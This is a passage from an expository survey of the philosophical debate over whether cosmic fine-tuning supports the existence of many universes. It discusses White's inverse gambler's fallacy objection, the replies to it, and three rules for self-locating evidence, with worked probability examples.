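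Juhl published *Fine-tuning is not surprising* (2006) between these two exchanges with White's side. Fumagalli (2025), in *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, groups it with works that treat fine-tuning as a brute fact, a view he rejects. Isaacs and colleagues list an analogy from Juhl's 2006 work, about a kidnapper with a mysterious card-sorting device, among those that philosophers have offered in defence of Hacking and White, which might suggest that Juhl had changed sides.

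Juhl probably hadn't changed his mind. Friederich cites his 2005 and 2007 papers as opposing the charge that the inference to many universes commits the inverse gambler's fallacy. The 2006 title also fits what Juhl said in 2005. If our universe's existence supports M and its fitness for life adds no further support, Juhl can agree with White that fine-tuning is no evidence for other universes and still think White's argument for this is wrong.

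## Whether being observers changes the evidence

Juhl's argument doesn't use the fact that we are observers, but an older answer to Hacking and White starts from it. As observers, we could only have found ourselves in a universe that permits life. This is an observation selection effect, a limit on what anyone can observe that comes from the conditions observers need to exist.

Leslie, McGrath and Whitaker each replied to Hacking in 1988 that his gambler would have seen the roll however it turned out, whereas nobody sees a universe that turns out lifeless. In *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, Bostrom brings the story closer to our situation by making the gambler wait outside until somebody rolls a double six. A gambler admitted under this rule has some reason to think there have been many rolls, because a single roll would probably not have produced a double six.

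### Jane's two awakenings

Saad, in *Fine-Tuning Should Make Us More Confident that Other Universes Exist*, presents McGrath's example alongside White's answer to it, both about a sleeper named Jane.

In McGrath's case, an unknown number of players each roll a pair of dice once, and Jane will wake if and only if at least one of them rolls a double six. She wakes and rightly infers that there were several players. Her chance of waking was 0.028 with one player and 0.131 with five, so her waking favours five players over one by a factor of 4.7. The factor is the same for E′, the statement that some universe permits life.

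In White's variant, Jane is one of an unknown number of sleepers, each with her own partner. Each sleeper wakes if and only if her partner rolls a double six. Jane wakes and draws the same conclusion, but this time it is a mistake, because her chance of waking was 1/36 however many other pairs there were.

Jane could not have observed a failed roll in either case, since she would have slept through it. So the fact that observers see only successes is not enough alone to support many trials. The cases differ in what White calls the converse selection effect. An ordinary selection effect guarantees that if we exist, our universe permits life. The converse effect holds if the existence of universes besides α makes us more likely to exist. Extra players give Jane more chances to wake in McGrath's case, but extra pairs don't in White's.

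White thinks we are like Jane in his example. He sees no reason to think we would have existed if a different universe had permitted life, and no mechanism connecting other universes with our existence.

### Could we have lived in another universe?

Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, argues that Hacking misdiagnosed the gambler's mistake. What matters is how the roll came to be observed, not whether the evidence concerns one specific roll, since McGrath's Jane can also give a name to the roll that woke her.

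He illustrates this with an urn. A fair coin toss decides whether it contains one ball (heads) or two (tails), and a separate fair toss for each ball decides whether it is big or small. A small ball comes out. If it came through a hole too narrow for big balls, the probability of tails rises from 1/2 to 3/5, because the chance that the urn held at least one small ball was 3/4 with two balls and 1/2 with one. If it came through a wide hole that lets out one ball at random, the probability of tails stays at 1/2, because the chance of a small ball coming out was 1/2 either way. Our observation of our universe is like the narrow-hole case, because we could only have observed a universe that permits life, whereas the gambler could have seen any roll.

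This doesn't yet answer White, whose Jane also sees only double sixes. Bradley therefore defends the converse selection effect directly. He argues that his own existence might require a planet with water and creatures with a particular history, or the actual matter in his brain. A different universe might have met either condition. The probability that any one universe does so is tiny, but each additional universe raises the probability that he exists. Even if he could not have had different parents, they and their ancestors might all have lived in another universe.

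White points out that if there were enough universes, some would probably contain people indistinguishable from us, and that we don't live in those. Bradley agrees, but replies that this shows only that a universe's qualities don't guarantee that we live in it. It leaves open whether we might have lived in one of those universes.

Bradley is right about that, but what "might have been" can still have been very unlikely. Suppose that α exists on either hypothesis, and that my chance of existing in each other universe is a hundredth of my chance of existing in α. Four extra universes then raise the probability of my existence by only 4%, a likelihood ratio of 1.04. To get a ratio near 5, Bradley has to suppose that I was about as likely to exist in each other universe as in α. This is close to Juhl's complaint that White privileges α.

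Bradley also has a fallback argument for anyone who thinks we could have existed only in α. Imagine a million people, each with a possible dice roll of their own. If there will be only one roll, the experimenters bring only the person whose roll it is to the laboratory. If there will be a million, they bring everyone. Each person there falls asleep and wakes only if their own roll is a double six. You find yourself in the laboratory, fall asleep and wake. Your double six was equally likely either way, but you were a million times more likely to be in the laboratory if there were a million rolls. White's Jane lacks this evidence because she knows from the start that she is one of the sleepers.

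With this example Bradley in effect arrives at Juhl's argument. The support for M comes from α's existence, and Bradley accepts that α's having the right constants adds no further support.

### Why it should matter that the universe is α

Bostrom wants an answer in which life does matter. He starts from the odd consequence of White's model noted earlier. In the example with one universe or five, learning that the universe with T1 is α cancels the support that E′ gives to there being five.

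If learning that α permits life lowers the odds that there are five universes, learning that only other universes do must raise them. In White's model it makes five universes certain, since the other four exist only if there are five. Someone who began at even odds and has learned E′ will be about 83% confident that there are five. They should then give a 35% probability to learning that α permits life, which would return their confidence to 50%, and a 65% probability to learning that only other universes do, which would raise it to 100%.

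Bostrom denies that our living in α justifies treating it so differently. He argues that we could not have lived there unless it permitted life, so our being there is not a further coincidence.

Juhl removes the oddity by making α's existence uncertain. Bostrom had already considered and rejected that move, because a universe of chaotic light rays would also be more likely to exist if there were many universes. In his parable, an angel knows that God has made either one universe or many, and a messenger reports that α exists. If the messenger went looking for α in particular, the report is evidence for many universes. If he visited a universe and came back with its name, it isn't, because he was bound to come back with some name. Bostrom thinks that arguing from α's existence wrongly assumes the first kind of messenger, since nobody picked α from a list of possible universes and then discovered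 that it was real.

A better model of our situation is a messenger who looks for a universe with observers and reports whichever one he finds. With 36 configurations, he is 4.7 times as likely to succeed if there are five universes as if there is one. It makes no difference which universe he names, and he would never report light rays. E′ therefore gives M its full support, and life is essential to the argument.

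White can still object that this messenger would have reported *any* inhabited universe, whereas I could perhaps have reported only my own. The parable assumes the converse selection effect without establishing it.

### Three rules for self-locating evidence

Isaacs and colleagues thought more analogies would not settle the matter, and turned to general theories of self-locating evidence. This is evidence about who or where one is in the world, rather than what the world is like. For example, "I am in a black room" is self-locating, while "Someone is in a black room" describes the world.

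They consider three rules. Each starts with a probability for every possible world, multiplies it by a weight, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The rules differ only in the weight:

- **Compartmentalized Conditionalization:** 1 if anybody in that world has your evidence, and 0 if nobody does.
- **Self-Indication:** the number of observers in that world who have your evidence.
- **Self-Sampling:** the proportion of that world's observers who have your evidence, or 0 if it has no observers.

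Suppose there are three equally likely worlds. The first contains one person in a black room, the second contains one person in a white room, and the third contains two people in black rooms and one in a white room. You find yourself in a black room, which rules out the second. The probability of the three-person world is now 1/2 under Compartmentalized Conditionalization, 2/3 under Self-Indication and 2/5 under Self-Sampling.

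To apply the rules to M, Isaacs and colleagues compare one universe with four. They model each universe as a room in one of four colours, with at most one occupant, and you find yourself in a black one. Every room certainly has an occupant in one version, while in the other, which represents fine-tuning, each has only a 1/10 chance of one. The table gives the factor by which your evidence multiplies the odds on many universes. The last column applies their formulas to the numbers used above for White's model.

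| Rule | Four universes, life certain | Four universes, 1/10 chance of life | Five universes, 1/36 chance of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized Conditionalization | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.93 |
| Self-Indication | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Self-Sampling | 1 | 3.4 | 4.73 |

All three rules favour many universes when life is improbable. Fine-tuning makes a difference under Compartmentalized Conditionalization and Self-Sampling, and Self-Sampling gives many universes no support without it. Under Self-Indication, the factor favouring many universes is the number of universes, however probable life is.

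In the last column, Self-Sampling gives 4.73, the same as E′ and the messenger who looks for observers, while Self-Indication gives Juhl's 5. Whether fine-tuning matters to the argument therefore depends partly on which rule is correct.

Each rule has serious problems. Suppose a coin toss decides whether one of three people sees a red light (heads) or two do (tails). If you see red, tails should surely become twice as likely as heads, but Compartmentalized Conditionalization leaves the odds unchanged because somebody sees red either way. Self-Indication favours heavily populated worlds almost regardless of the details of our evidence. Self-Sampling leads to the doomsday argument. If a device has a one-in-a-million chance of soon ending humanity, the argument makes it almost certain that the device will go off, because otherwise we would be such a small proportion of everyone who ever lives.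 Self-Sampling also requires a decision about who counts as an observer.

The choice of rule can matter enormously. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine the argument that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. They compare the hypothesis that intelligence evolves on most planets with life to the hypothesis that it evolves on only one in 10^1000. Every evolved civilization will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. Under Self-Sampling, the mere fact that we evolved therefore doesn't favour either hypothesis, provided that intelligence evolves somewhere under both. Self-Indication favours easy evolution by a factor of about 10^1000.

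Anyone who rejects Self-Indication needs other evidence about how hard intelligence was to evolve, such as abilities that evolved more than once. Octopuses have memory and use tools, although their last common ancestor with us was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record rules out many particular ways in which intelligence might have been hard to evolve, but does not rule out that it was exceedingly hard.

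### A result that does not depend on the rule

For M, the choice of rule matters less. Isaacs and colleagues prove that any rule that meets certain conditions will favour many universes over one. They assume, as White does, that universes are independent and equally likely to contain life. They also assume that observers get their evidence from inside their own universe and know that somebody exists. Finally, our evidence must not favour one world over another if the two differ only in ways that don't affect anyone's evidence, such as how many empty universes they contain.

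The proof is easiest to follow with two universes. With a 1/36 chance of life in each, the probability that exactly one universe is inhabited is 0.028 if there is one universe and 0.054 if there are two. Once we know that exactly one is inhabited, we can't learn from anything we observe inside it whether there is also an empty one. The evidence therefore still favors two universes over one by nearly 2 to 1, and the possibility that both are inhabited can only increase that ratio.

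This argument works for any number of universes below 1/p, where p is the chance of life in each, so here it covers up to 35 universes. For larger collections, Isaacs and colleagues must also assume that if every universe had life, our evidence would not favour there being only one. They admit that this assumption is less secure. It can fail under Self-Sampling if our universe has an unusually small population.

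White's calculation violates the condition about empty universes. If exactly one universe is inhabited, the probability that it is α is 1 if α is the only universe and 1/2 if there are two. Learning that it is α therefore favours a single universe by 2 to 1, although no inhabitant could tell the difference. Bostrom noticed this oddity, and the theorem makes it look hard to avoid for anyone who wants White's conclusion.

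### Replies since 2022

Boyce answers Isaacs and colleagues in *Fine Tuning Indexical Evidence*. Without challenging their theorems, he objects that "I exist in a fine-tuned universe" comes with several other pieces of information, including that *this universe exists*. As in his other defence of White, he treats that as background knowledge and asks what evidence fine-tuning then adds.

In his model, two coins separately decide whether each of two rooms exists. Una sleeps in Room 1 if it exists, and Dua in Room 2. Each wakes if and only if a roll of the dice in her room is a double six. Jane is one of them but wakes without knowing which. The table shows the probability that both rooms exist as she takes more information into account. The last piece of information is "I am in this context", where a context is one observer at one time in one possible world.

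| What Jane takes into account | Waking takes a double six | Waking is certain |
|---|---|---|
| The set-up only | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| This room exists | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| I am awake in this room | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| I am in this context (Self-Indication) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| I am in this context (the other two rules) | 0.497 | 0.333 |

All the support for there being two rooms comes from "this room exists". Being awake adds no support, and under two of the rules the last step is slight evidence against two rooms. *Fine Tuning Indexical Evidence* therefore concludes that there may be a good argument for M from our universe's existence, but probably not from its fine-tuning.

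The two columns show that this is less favourable to White than it seems. Under Self-Sampling, Jane ends up 33% confident that there are two rooms if she was certain to wake, and almost 50% confident if waking required a double six. Boyce says that fine-tuning here reduces the evidence *against* many universes. But how confident someone should be in M depends on the final figure, which fine-tuning raises. Boyce's defence works better under Self-Indication, where the final figure is the same in both columns.

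Ruyant (2024) also examines how to separate background from evidence and how to understand words like "this", but reaches a different conclusion. He thinks there are reasons to resist the argument from fine-tuning to a multiverse, but that White's objection is not one of them. Boyce's (2025) conference talk, *Fine-Tuning is Not Evidence for a Multiverse*, returns to the analogies in which a selection effect makes one improbable event evidence for many trials.

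Saad argues that we can make progress without settling who is right. Suppose we give equal probability to being McGrath's Jane and to being White's. With one roller, the chance of waking is 0.028 in both cases. With two, it is 0.055 in McGrath's case and still 0.028 in White's, for an average of 0.041. Waking is therefore about 1.5 times as likely with two rollers as with one, which makes it evidence for two. On this view, fine-tuning raises our confidence in M as long as we are unsure whether White's objection succeeds.

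The argument depends on our having more confidence in McGrath's case than in one where extra rollers make waking less likely. Saad also considers a case of this second kind, in which Jane wakes only if *every* roller gets a double six. If we divided our confidence equally between the two cases, the average chance of waking with two rollers would be exactly 1/36, and the support for two rollers would disappear. Saad's more careful model gives the second case half the probability of McGrath's, partly because he knows of no explicit argument that fine-tuning counts against M.

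Boyce and Swenson argue in *The Fine-Tuning Argument Against the Multiverse* that if Hacking and White are right, fine-tuning tends to favour a single universe over many. Anyone persuaded by this should not treat fine-tuning as neutral on White's view. Whether Saad's averaging still supports M would then depend on how strongly fine-tuning counts against M if White is right, and how strongly it counts for M if he is wrong.
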